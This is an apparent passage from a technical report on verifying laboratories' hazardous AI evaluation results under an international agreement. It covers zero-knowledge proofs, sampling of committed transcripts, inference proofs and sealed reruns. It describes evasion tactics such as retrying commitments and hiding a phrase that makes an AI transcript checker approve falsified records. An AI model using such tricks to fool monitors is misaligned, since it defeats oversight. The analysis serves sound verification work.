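Google's estimate of the attack's speed is much less certain. Babbush and colleagues assume a future machine's control system would react in 10 microseconds, and they add 50% for overhead. At 15 microseconds each, 70 million Toffoli gates would take about 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might redirect one in transit. Google also estimates that the machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, assuming about one error per thousand operations. These figures attracted attention because they made the threat seem near, but they depend on assumptions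 about hardware that nobody has built at that scale.

The proofs also don't show when anyone will build a quantum computer that can break common encryption. Bischoff says Google's finding means this could happen by the end of the decade, but Google's own date, 2029, is its target for changing its encryption. Gidney puts the chance of a code-breaking machine within years at between 10% and 50%.

The proofs also may not last, because their final stage uses elliptic-curve cryptography and a large enough quantum computer could forge them. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the irony. This weakness does no harm today, but an agreement that needs proofs to stay convincing for decades would have to use a different kind.

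### The checker needs checking

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Google's checking program had errors, since fixed, that let a false claim pass. The errors did not affect Google's claim about its own circuits. But if the checking program is wrong, a proof can be mathematically valid even though the claim is false. Trail of Bits argues that these proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than scientific experts.

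The security company found the errors only because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions. An inspector should therefore have independent specialists attack the checking program before anyone relies on it. In the biology example, the specialists would need to examine both the program that marks the answers and the equations that represent the model. The laboratory should keep its hidden records until the specialists finish, because a corrected program needs a new proof.

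Google's revised paper, dated 17 April, lists different hashes from the first version because Google hashed a different form of the circuit file. Babbush and colleagues explain that the circuits are identical, but an outsider can't confirm this from the hashes alone. Fixing the file format in advance, as Anthropic does for its ledger, would avoid this small problem.

### The rediscovery in France

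On 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement, a researcher at the French institute Inria published circuits of nearly the same size, along with the code to build them. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports one circuit with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. Each needs fewer gates but slightly more qubits than Google's equivalent.

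Schrottenloher could draw on Google's published work without breaking the zero-knowledge proof. The part of adding points that takes the most computation is multiplying two numbers without using much extra memory. Google researchers had explained a better way to do this a few months earlier, in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. The method runs Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors on one number, records the choice made at each step, and then replays those choices on other numbers. Gidney writes that his team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers. He confirms that Schrottenloher's key ideas are the same as Google's, though some details differ.

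Google's announcement also helped Schrottenloher. Babbush and colleagues concede that their proof revealed two features of the design, though both were common in earlier work. Schrottenloher took his overall plan for the attack from their paper, and the published limits on qubits and gates gave him a target.

The key ideas stayed hidden for about two months, and the exact circuits for longer. Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for "only a few days", but dated accounts from those involved contradict this. On 17 April, 17 days after the announcement, Trail of Bits still did not know how the circuit worked and could only suggest what problems Google must have solved. The fault discovered early on was in the checking program and did not expose the circuit. On 1 June Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match it. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic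 for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) described a circuit with about 45% less counted work than one of Google's proved limits, but could not compare it with Google's actual figures because Google had not disclosed them.

### Did the announcement speed up the rediscovery?

The timing suggests that it did, but Schrottenloher was already working on the problem before the publicity. He had co-written a different design that used very few qubits and far more gates, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Another group posted a paper on a related method only days after Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response to it. Somebody in this active field might have found the improvement within a year or so anyway.

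A public contest is better evidence that the secrecy drew people in. Gidney says Google's paper led directly to a contest to improve these circuits. He seems to mean the one that *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes, in which more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to shrink a point-addition circuit. A computer scored each entry by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates, and anyone could build on the best entry so far. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who wrote *ECDSA.Fail* with the organisers, is also an author of Google's paper.

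By 26 July, the contestants had reduced the score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, half of Google's 2.993 billion. The contest task was somewhat easier than the one in the real attack, but Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to the harder task and still needed fewer qubits and gates than Google had reported. Schrottenloher's design was public for much of this time, so it is unclear how quickly people could have matched Google from the announcement alone. But the contest shows how much effort a small research problem can attract once people know that a better answer exists and a computer can check their attempts.

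### Gidney's objections and a confidential proof

Gidney concludes that the practice has negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and that researchers should publish openly. He is probably right about these circuits, because no existing machine can run the attack and defenders can plan better if they know its details. But a laboratory with a working method for making a virus more contagious can't reasonably publish it. It could send its proof only to inspectors, which would weaken some of Gidney's three objections more than others.

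One objection is that refusing to share a result attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could increase the number of people working on one of its problems a hundredfold. A confidential proof avoids most of this attention if nobody talks about it, but that is hard to guarantee. In November 2026, strangers guessed the paper title that a cryptographer had hashed. According to Aaronson, the cryptographer had learned of the paper in a briefing.

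Even without a leak, the United States and China would receive everything sent to the draft agreement's technical body. Far fewer people would learn of the result than after a public announcement, but both governments could put large teams to work on it.

Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Confidentiality doesn't remove this risk, because every inspector who accepts the proof learns that the claim is true. The laboratory can only make the claim less informative. It might prove that a score falls within a permitted range without giving the number, or leave out precise resource requirements that a rival could aim for.

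The 62% score in the biology example is a weaker clue than the one Google gave. A proof that somebody has an exploit for a named program, or a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, would be closer to the Google case. A computer can often check such claims, so they suit both zero-knowledge proofs and the kind of search that Long and colleagues organised. The results that are easiest to prove this way may therefore also be easy to rediscover. But no program can check a better laboratory protocol for growing a virus, and finding one would usually take physical experiments.

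Publishing the checking program lets outsiders look for errors, as Trail of Bits did, but it also lets them score their own attempts at the hidden problem. If the parties keep the program private, their own specialists have to find every error. If the program would help someone search for a solution, the parties could give it to several independent teams of vetted specialists, preferably chosen by governments that don't trust each other.

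Gidney's last objection is that a proof identifies whom to threaten. He uses the term "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", which means beating people until they reveal their secrets. If code-breaking quantum computers already existed, he writes, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. Sending the proof only to inspectors keeps it from ordinary criminals but may deliver it to foreign intelligence services, which are better at theft and coercion. The proof adds less danger when the other signatories already know the laboratory has a capable model, as they would in the biology example, than when it reveals a method nobody suspected. Destroying the transcripts would leave less to steal, but the staff would still remember what they had read, and the model could write new ones.

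Google's reasons for using a proof apply only partly to hazardous AI research. The need to support an alarming claim is even stronger between rival states, which have good reason to doubt each other's unsupported statements. A confidential proof could also warn other signatories to prepare for a danger without telling them how to cause it. But Google needed to keep its circuits secret only while the world moved to new encryption. Trail of Bits cautions that even then, a zero-knowledge proof can't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders benefit from the details. A two-month delay would help very little with a biological method that nobody can patch.

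Before accepting such a proof, the inspector and the laboratory should therefore search the laboratory's earlier papers, code and talks for the ideas behind the hidden result. If a competent outsider could combine those ideas, as Schrottenloher did, they should assume the method will soon be public and start preparing defences.

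## Checking a random sample of the records

An inspector may not have to check all 10,000 transcripts in the biology example. Once the laboratory has committed to the whole set, a public random draw can pick a few, and the laboratory opens only those. If many of the transcripts are false, even a small sample will probably include a false one. Checking a sample takes far less work than proving a claim about every transcript, but the inspector may learn something dangerous from each opened transcript.

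### Committing before the draw

The check has five steps:

1. The laboratory publishes the root of its Merkle tree, which fixes every transcript and every mark.
2. At a time set in the test plan, a randomness beacon (a public service that issues fresh random numbers on a schedule) publishes its next value.
3. Everyone hashes that value together with the root and a counter. The remainder after dividing each hash by 10,000 gives the number of a transcript to open, and they skip any repeats.
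4. The laboratory opens those transcripts, and the inspector checks them against the root.
5. The inspector tests whether each opened record is true.

If the laboratory knew which records would be checked before it committed to its records, it could falsify only the others. An inspector who chose the sample could ask for the answers most useful to a weapons programme at home.

If the parties skipped the beacon and calculated the selection from the root alone, as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic does, the laboratory could cheat by retrying in private. It could change one nonce each time until the sample contained no false records. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on a system that proves randomly chosen pieces of a model's calculation. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With a sample large enough to catch the cheating 65% of the time, the attack succeeded after an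 average of three attempts.

An outside random number stops this only if the laboratory commits to a single root and gets a single draw. Lim and Yong point out that a cheater could register many commitments before the beacon announces its number and use whichever one escaped detection, or keep asking for retries. A laboratory could also wait to see which files were selected and claim to have lost the incriminating ones. The plan should therefore count any transcript the laboratory fails to open as false.

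Signatories who don't trust any beacon could each commit to a random number, reveal it after the root is published, and hash all the numbers together. The result is unpredictable if at least one signatory chose its number at random and kept it secret until then. The last to reveal could still work out the result and then refuse to reveal its number, so the plan also needs a penalty for that.

### How many transcripts to open

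Suppose the model answered 7,200 questions correctly and the laboratory wants to report 6,200. To lower the score by ten points, the laboratory would have to alter 1,000 transcripts, for example by replacing correct answers with wrong ones from a weaker model.

If a fraction *f* of the records is false, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* draws all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

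1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.1 and *n* = 29, this is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. The total number of transcripts hardly matters, so 29 draws would work about as well on a million records if a tenth of them were false. For small values of *f*, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/*f* draws. (The formula allows repeats. Skipping them raises the chance slightly, and the table takes account of this.)

| False transcripts out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance | Correct answers opened in those draws, at a score of 62% |
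|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29 | 18 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 | About 185 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 | About 1,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 | About 5,900 |

A few false records barely change an average such as 62%. They matter much more if the laboratory says that its model failed every attempt at a particular task. One hidden success would refute that claim, and a random sample of 300 records would include it only 3% of the time. The inspector could ask to see every attempt at that task, but those transcripts may be the most dangerous in the set.

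A low chance of detection also calls for a harsher penalty. Lim and Yong note that a penalty deters a cheat who weighs only the expected gain when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough, but if it is 3%, the penalty has to be more than 33 times the gain, which states may find hard to impose on each other.

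Drawing a false record helps only if the inspector recognises it. An expert can see that the laboratory marked a good answer wrong, but usually can't tell which model wrote a bad one. If the inspector's test detects only half of the false records drawn, the chance of catching the laboratory with 29 draws falls to 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%, and the inspector needs 59 draws to restore it to 95%.

Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. If the graders accidentally mismarked 0.5% of the transcripts, a random sample of 300 would include at least one mistake 78% of the time. The parties could agree to fail the laboratory only if at least five of the 300 are wrong, which would cut false alarms to about 2%. A laboratory that altered 1,000 transcripts would still fail almost every time, but one that altered 100 would pass more than half the time. The parties have to settle this threshold before the draw,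 or they will argue over every discrepancy.

### Limiting what the inspector reads

The formula for the chance of catching a false record also gives the chance that an inspector will open a dangerous one. If 1% of the transcripts contain working instructions for causing serious harm, an inspector who opens 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The hazard grows if each signatory draws a separate sample. Ten signatories drawing 300 each would together open about 2,600 different transcripts, so they should share one sample and, if possible, one inspector.

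Better still, a sealed machine could check the sample without showing it to anyone. Given the weights, the opened transcripts and the random numbers from the original run, it would check whether the committed model would have produced each word. It can do this from the finished answers, without generating new ones. It would release only the number of transcripts that matched.

An honest laboratory would often fail an exact comparison. When Lim and Yong repeated 20 calculations with the same model and input on one graphics chip, four gave different text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes existing methods that allow for such differences. One of them, TOPLOC, records 258 bytes of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens and later compares them with a fresh calculation. That comes to about 16 kilobytes for each transcript in the example. These methods don't suit an ordinary customer,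 because the checker needs the weights and the full prompt, but a sealed machine could hold both. The laboratory would have to save the extra values during the original run and include them in its commitment.

It would be simpler for the inspector to open only harmless transcripts, which the test's owner could provide for by mixing ordinary biology questions with the hazardous ones. This would expose a laboratory that used a weaker model for the whole test. However, the harmless answers are evidence about the hazardous ones only if the laboratory treated both kinds alike. The laboratory can tell which questions are harmless, so it could answer those honestly and falsify the rest.

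An AI model inside the sealed machine could read the transcripts and check their marks. Both sides would agree on the model, its instructions and the few numbers it may release. They would probably choose a model with public weights so that each side could study it beforehand. Because no person would see the transcripts, the model could read all 10,000 instead of a sample. Even a model that recognised only half of all false records would have a 50% chance of finding a single altered transcript, compared with 3% for a person reading 300.

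That comparison assumes the reader makes mistakes at random, but a dishonest laboratory would try to cause them. With its own copy of the reader, it could experiment until it found a kind of false answer that always passed, or a phrase it could hide in a transcript to make the reader approve it. The parties could agree on several possible readers and let the beacon choose one after the laboratory has committed, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add a secret filter for such tricks, provided the filter can't alter the transcripts and can release only a yes or no.

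The machine that reads the transcripts will sometimes flag honest ones. If it flagged 0.5% of 10,000 honest transcripts, the laboratory would have to explain 50 of them without showing them to anyone. The laboratory could propose a follow-up question for the machine, such as whether a flagged answer differs from the answer key only in its units. The inspector would have to approve each question before the machine answered it.

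### Checking parts of a model's calculation

Researchers have also used sampling to check a single answer. The laboratory commits to the intermediate numbers that the model produced while writing the answer, and some of the steps are chosen at random for checking. Several systems published in 2026 work this way and require much less computation than proving every step.

The fastest of these checks follows a random path backwards through the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) start with one output number, recompute it from the numbers that feed into it, pick one of those at random, and repeat until they reach the input. On Meta's Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate numbers took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof on the same computer. In their experiments,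 the method could distinguish the chat version of the model from its base model, and none of their attempts to forge the intermediate numbers came close to passing.

A more skilful forger might evade the check more often. Anchuri and colleagues show that if somebody alters one number in a layer of *N*, checking a single path finds the change with a probability of at most 1/*N*, or about 0.02% for a layer of 4,096 numbers. They have no general guarantee for language models against a cheat who can forge anything. The check also reveals some of the model's weights to the inspector.

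Lim and Yong instead divide the calculation into large pieces and prove a few of them, always including the first and the last. For Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 pieces in 21 minutes, after spending about 13.5 hours running the model in whole-number arithmetic. The run was limited to eight tokens. They chose three of the five pieces at random from the 161 in the middle, so a single false piece among them would have had a 1.9% chance of being checked. At that rate, catching the same kind of cheating with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. The system also doesn't reliably hide the weights.

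Song's system does hide the weights, and it checks the calculation that the company actually ran instead of a whole-number copy. By default, it accepts an answer if less than half of the computational work is wrong and less than half of the tokens break the model's rules for choosing words. Each draw then has at least an even chance of finding a violation large enough to matter. The system makes 105 draws from each of three groups, enough to withstand a cheat who retries 2⁶⁴ times. If an outside source supplies the random numbers, 51 draws from each group give a somewhat weaker guarantee. One such proof, for a model with only 600 million parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

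That tolerance is reasonable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, because nearly all the computation would be wrong. It is far too loose for a hazardous test, where changing a few words can make a correct protocol useless. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth would take 2,073 draws and multiply the cost by about 6.6, and the laboratory could still change a few words undetected.

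*IMMACULATE* (2026) checks fewer than one in 100,000 replies, which slows the service by less than 1%. At that rate, a company that answers a billion requests could still have thousands of replies checked, but in a test with 10,000 transcripts, most likely none would be checked.

For the biology test, the laboratory could prove every step of 300 randomly chosen transcripts, which contain about 600,000 tokens. At the 110 tokens a second that Razzaq reports for FlashProve, this would take about 1.5 hours on one H100, if FlashProve could accept transcripts of this length. *Sable* (2026), which describes a different proof system, gives FlashProve's proving time as 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token. At that rate, the proofs would take 1.6 hours for the model that Anthropic tested and about nine hours for one with 100 billion active parameters.

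The saving isn't very valuable here, since proving all 10,000 transcripts would take only about 51 hours on the same chip and would also catch a single altered record. Sampling would help more with tests in which a model works for a long time on each problem. At 100,000 tokens per transcript, proving the full set would take at least 105 days on one chip, while proving 300 transcripts would take about three days. FlashProve and the systems of Song and of Lim and Yong all require the checker to have the prompt and the reply, so proving only a sample reduces computing time but doesn't make the sampled transcripts any safer to check.

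### Runs that nobody recorded

These checks apply only to records that the laboratory has committed to. If it ran the test five times and committed only to the run with the lowest score, every transcript in the sample would be genuine, however large the sample. The inspector also needs evidence that the laboratory ran nothing else, and the main proposal for getting it is to account for every chip's time.

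Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of all the work its chips do, and that inspectors rerun parts of the declared jobs in a second data centre that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, to estimate the total amount of work independently of the register. A laboratory that logged a secret run as idle time would then have to explain the electricity it used. If it logged the run as ordinary customer traffic instead, inspectors would discover the lie only if they chose that entry to rerun.

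The method suits large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deliberately covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and finds that even at that scale the sensors and the trusted data centres need more research. By comparison, a secret repeat of the biology test with a 100-billion-parameter model would take roughly an hour on one H100 at full speed. Chips usually generate text well below full speed, so ten hours may be more realistic.

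A data centre with 10,000 such chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Even if the inspectors accounted for 99% of them, 72,000 would remain unexplained, enough to secretly repeat a ten-hour run 7,200 times. At full speed, the chips could also perform about 2.6 × 10²³ training operations in those hours, more than the draft agreement's entire limit for post-training. Random checks of the register wouldn't help much either. If the inspectors reran 300 randomly chosen chip-hours, they would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of hitting a single ten-hour run.

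The parties could get a much tighter limit by accounting for the computing done in a smaller place. Suppose the test's owner releases the questions only to a sealed cluster of 16 chips, which runs the test over two days. That is 768 chip-hours, and 1% of it is less than eight. The laboratory couldn't repeat the test elsewhere, because the questions would never leave the cluster in readable form. Scher and Thiergart also suggest strong security to keep a model's weights from leaving a monitored data centre, which would prevent secret runs of that model on other chips. But a laboratory usually has copies of its model before the test begins, and it could use them to practise on similar questions of its own.

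People may notice violations that the meters miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, which takes relatively little preparation and no new technology. Whether these measures work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training project might involve dozens of engineers, but one person could repeat a test of this size overnight.

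## Letting inspectors repeat the test in a sealed setting

An inspector can also check the laboratory's 62% result by running the test again. This needs no new cryptography, and it works even if the laboratory has lost its transcripts. However, the model has to write hazardous answers a second time, and an inspector who reads them may learn as much as the laboratory's staff did. The parties can restrict what the inspector handles and takes away, but most restrictions also weaken the evidence.

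### From a full rerun to a harmless substitute

In a full rerun, the laboratory gives the inspector the model's weights, questions, answer key, prompts and tools. The inspector runs the test on a separate machine, reads the answers, and can try to beat the laboratory's score with better prompts or further training. This gives the strongest evidence, because the inspector can judge whether the laboratory marked the answers fairly and elicited the model's abilities well. But it also repeats, rebuilds and spreads the hazard. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests sharing private tests with outside auditors so they can reproduce the results. That is reasonable when the laboratory and its government both trust the auditor, but a full rerun by a rival state would give that state the dangerous model.

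A safer version keeps everything on the laboratory's premises and lets only the score leave. The two sides put a machine with no network connection in a guarded room. The inspector examines the testing program, compares the model's fingerprint with the published commitment, and chooses which questions to rerun. The machine then displays the number of correct answers, and nobody sees the answers themselves. A matching score would show that the committed model can still do what the laboratory reported. The rerun uses the dangerous capability again, but it doesn't require anyone to recreate or spread it. Attestation could provide further evidence that the machine ran the agreed program.

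Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a data centre that both sides trust to keep secrets, rather than in a room that belongs to the laboratory. They warn, however, that it may be hard to ensure that the laboratory brings the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends building small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure. Until those exist, inspectors could watch the laboratory's researchers run the test. Scher and Thiergart consider this better than an unverified report, but inspectors may struggle to tell whether they are seeing the real code, and anyone who can see the screen may also see the answers.

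An inspector can test a model's ability better with new questions than by rerunning the old ones. A model that the laboratory trained to fail the original test may still succeed on new questions about the same subject, and a model trained on the original answers will probably score lower. Developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to SecureBio, though running one costs far less.

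New questions create the hazard again and can leak dangerous information to either side. The inspector's government might want the model to solve a problem for its own weapons programme, and the laboratory could learn from the questions what that government already knows. Releasing only the total score for several hundred questions prevents most of the first kind of leak. To prevent the second, the questions have to stay encrypted until they are inside the sealed machine, although somebody still has to confirm that they are fair. To compare their difficulty with that of the old questions, the parties could first try both sets on an older model that they all have. If it scored 40% on the old set and 35% on the new one, the inspector should expect the laboratory's model to do somewhat worse on the new set as well.

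If the laboratory already sells access to its model, the inspector could ask it the questions through the ordinary customer interface. Scher and Thiergart note that a similar score would suggest the model in use is the one the laboratory tested. This takes few resources, but the model's safeguards would probably block hazardous questions, and the laboratory would see every question that got through.

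The least revealing choice is a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as designing an experiment on an ordinary laboratory microbe instead of a dangerous virus. The check doesn't reproduce or spread anything hazardous, so the inspector could even read the answers. But the result supports the laboratory's claim only if performance on the harmless task predicts performance on the hazardous one.

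### Whether harmless tasks predict hazardous performance

Recent evidence is discouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested models that learn patterns in protein sequences, some trained on every kind of protein and others trained without viral proteins. The researchers had the models rank mutations by their effects and scored the rankings against laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed the score on other proteins.

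The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew as Maiwald and colleagues scaled the models up. The filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. An inspector who used non-viral proteins as a harmless substitute would have concluded that the two kinds of model were equally capable.

Ordinary language models show the same pattern. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text stripped of material related to biological threats. The filtering did not lower the models' scores on general tests, but they did poorly on questions about the missing subject. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so even a hazardous test can give different results depending on whether the model is allowed to search for documents.

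The researchers in both experiments deliberately created a gap in the models' knowledge, whereas *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing models on routine and dual-use laboratory tasks. One task was to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, and a more hazardous one was to disguise such pieces from the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Four models attempted the hazardous task often enough to give usable scores. Among those four, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the routine design task (0.96 out of 1) and lowest on the hazardous one (0.39). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94 and 0.78. An inspector who saw only these two models' routine scores would have had no warning of the large difference on the hazardous task.

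Four models are too few to measure the relationship well, and refusals make it even harder to measure. Three of the other models refused the hazardous task every time, and the fourth refused it more than 90% of the time, even though Liu and colleagues had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. Testing a model on a harmless task would usually reveal nothing about such refusals.

Written tests are themselves a substitute for laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found much less benefit in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using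 a type of virus common in gene therapy. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, notably growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

That trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models might help novices much more. But Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on biology tests, so the trial is still a reason not to treat written scores as a measure of practical help.

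A good substitute would need to involve the same kind of work as the hazardous task. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judges SecureBio's virology test to be much more informative about biological risk than a test of general laboratory biology, because the virology questions cover practical know-how relevant to making animal viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and building a viable organism as distinct technical achievements. However, the closer a substitute is to the hazardous task, the more dangerous its answers are likely to be.

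Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to validate substitutes. Researchers would describe each task along many dimensions and calculate how similar the tasks are. They would then check whether scores on the substitute predict scores on similar tasks that they can safely test. The paper suggests, as an example of a minimum standard, that the substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction.

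That standard may be good enough for deciding which models need closer study, but it is too weak for checking one laboratory's score. Suppose models' scores on a hazardous test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A substitute test that explained 25% of the variation would reduce the typical prediction error only to 20 × √0.75, or about 17 points, which is too large for an inspector to distinguish a score of 62% from one of 72%.

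Harmless questions are more useful for identifying the model in the sealed room than for checking its hazardous score, which still requires hazardous questions. If that model scores 80% on the harmless questions and the model that customers use scores 60%, the laboratory has probably brought a different model or changed its settings.

### How closely the two scores should agree

An honest rerun won't give exactly 62%, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the inspector reruns 400 attempts and each is independent of the others, the standard error of the new score is

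√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 0.024

About 95% of such reruns would score within 4.8 percentage points (1.96 standard errors) of the true rate. If the true rate is 62%, the inspector should therefore expect between 229 and 267 correct answers. The laboratory's own score is also subject to chance, but because it is based on 10,000 attempts, this widens the margin only to 4.9 points.

A rerun of this size can expose a large lie. If the model's true rate were 72%, the result would fall outside the expected range about 99% of the time, compared with only about 22% if the true rate were 65%. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 9,000 attempts, nearly as many as the original test.

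An honest laboratory would also fail about one rerun in 20 by chance. The parties could agree beforehand to run another 400 attempts if the laboratory fails, and to accuse it only if it fails again. An honest laboratory would then fail both reruns in about one inspection in 400, while one whose true rate was 72% would still fail both about 98% of the time.

A small rerun can appear to confirm a score that is wrong. With 20 attempts, the margin of error is 21 points, so a true rate of 72% would usually look consistent with the claim. For studies of whether AI helps people do harm, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that any effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance. An inspector could likewise accept the laboratory's score only if the rerun rules out a gap of more than five points between that score and the true rate. An honest laboratory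 would pass this stricter test about 30% of the time with 400 attempts and about 99% of the time with 2,000.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when the model answers the same question repeatedly, because it will usually be right every time or wrong every time. Twenty attempts at one question therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of 20 questions.

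Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of attempts at each question and ρ measures how alike those attempts are. If ρ is 0, the attempts are independent. If it is 1, every attempt at a question has the same result. The table gives the 95% margin for 400 attempts when the inspector draws the questions at random from a large pool.

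| How the inspector divides 400 attempts | Margin if ρ = 0 | Margin if ρ = 0.5 | Margin if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, one attempt each | 4.8 points | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 80 questions, five attempts each | 4.8 points | 8.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 20 questions, 20 attempts each | 4.8 points | 15.4 points | 21.3 points |

The inspector should therefore ask as many different questions as possible. When the inspector brings new questions, the same correction applies to the laboratory's original score. If the laboratory's 10,000 attempts were 20 tries at each of 500 questions, and ρ, the correlation between tries at the same question, was 0.5, they would count as only about 950 independent attempts. The margin of error on the difference between that score and one from 400 new questions would be about 5.7 points, even if both sets were equally hard.

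Reusing the laboratory's questions avoids much of this uncertainty, because the inspector can compare the two runs question by question. With ρ at 0.5 and one new attempt at each of 400 questions, the margin falls to about 3.4 points. The sealed machine could read the laboratory's earlier scores, check them against the commitment and release only the average difference, so the inspector wouldn't learn which questions the model can answer.

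Scores also vary by chance much more on some tasks than on others. Liu and colleagues ran each task ten times and reported the standard error of each average. For Claude Sonnet 4, the standard error was 0.01 on designing DNA pieces and 0.14 on programming a laboratory robot. The average of a second set of ten runs could therefore differ from the first by about 0.03 on the design task and almost 0.4 on the robot task through chance alone. The parties should measure this variation in the original run before they decide how close a rerun has to be.

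Both runs also need the same prompts, tools, time limits and rules for handling refusals. A model with web access may do better months later because a relevant article has since been published, so the inspector would need a saved copy of the pages the model used in the first run.

### When the dangerous model no longer exists

A laboratory that trains a model to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, may want to delete it as soon as the test is over. An inspector who arrives after the deletion can repeat the test only if somebody rebuilds the model. Rebuilding it recreates the hazard, and anyone who follows the work may learn how to make another.

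The inspector's rebuilt model wouldn't be an exact copy of the original, because small differences in rounding, or in the order in which the chips add numbers, can accumulate during training. If it scored 55% instead of the reported 62%, the laboratory might have lied, or the same training process might just produce slightly different models. The inspector would have to build several dangerous models to find out which.

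Repeating the test with a smaller model would be cheaper and perhaps safer, but it might not show the same effect. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, and removing viral proteins from the training data significantly reduced only the two largest models' ability to predict the effects of mutations. An inspector who repeated that experiment with the smallest model might have wrongly concluded that the filtering made no difference.

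Deleting a model may also provide less safety than it seems to. Maiwald and colleagues took models trained without viral proteins and trained them further on the missing data. Even in the most expensive case, the models regained the lost performance after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. This took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/400 of the draft agreement's reporting threshold. A large language model would cost more to retrain, but a laboratory that deletes a dangerous model and keeps the special training data may be able to restore it quickly and without anyone noticing.

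Delaying the deletion would usually be safer. The laboratory could encrypt the model after the test, split the key with the inspector so that neither could open the file alone, and set a date for the rerun. After the rerun, both sides would watch the laboratory destroy the file and the training data. Thieves might still steal the model if they obtained both parts of the key, so the wait should last weeks rather than years. If the laboratory has already deleted the model, the inspector should normally rely on the committed records and interviews and accept a weaker conclusion, because rebuilding a weapon-related model just to confirm a percentage is hard to justify.

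### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors would face a similar problem under a treaty to dismantle warheads, because they would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. One approach uses an information barrier, an automated system that measures the object, processes the secret data internally and shows only whether the object passed. But *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) points out that the owner might tamper with the electronics, that the inspector might use them to spy, and that engineers have found it difficult to build a system that both sides trust.

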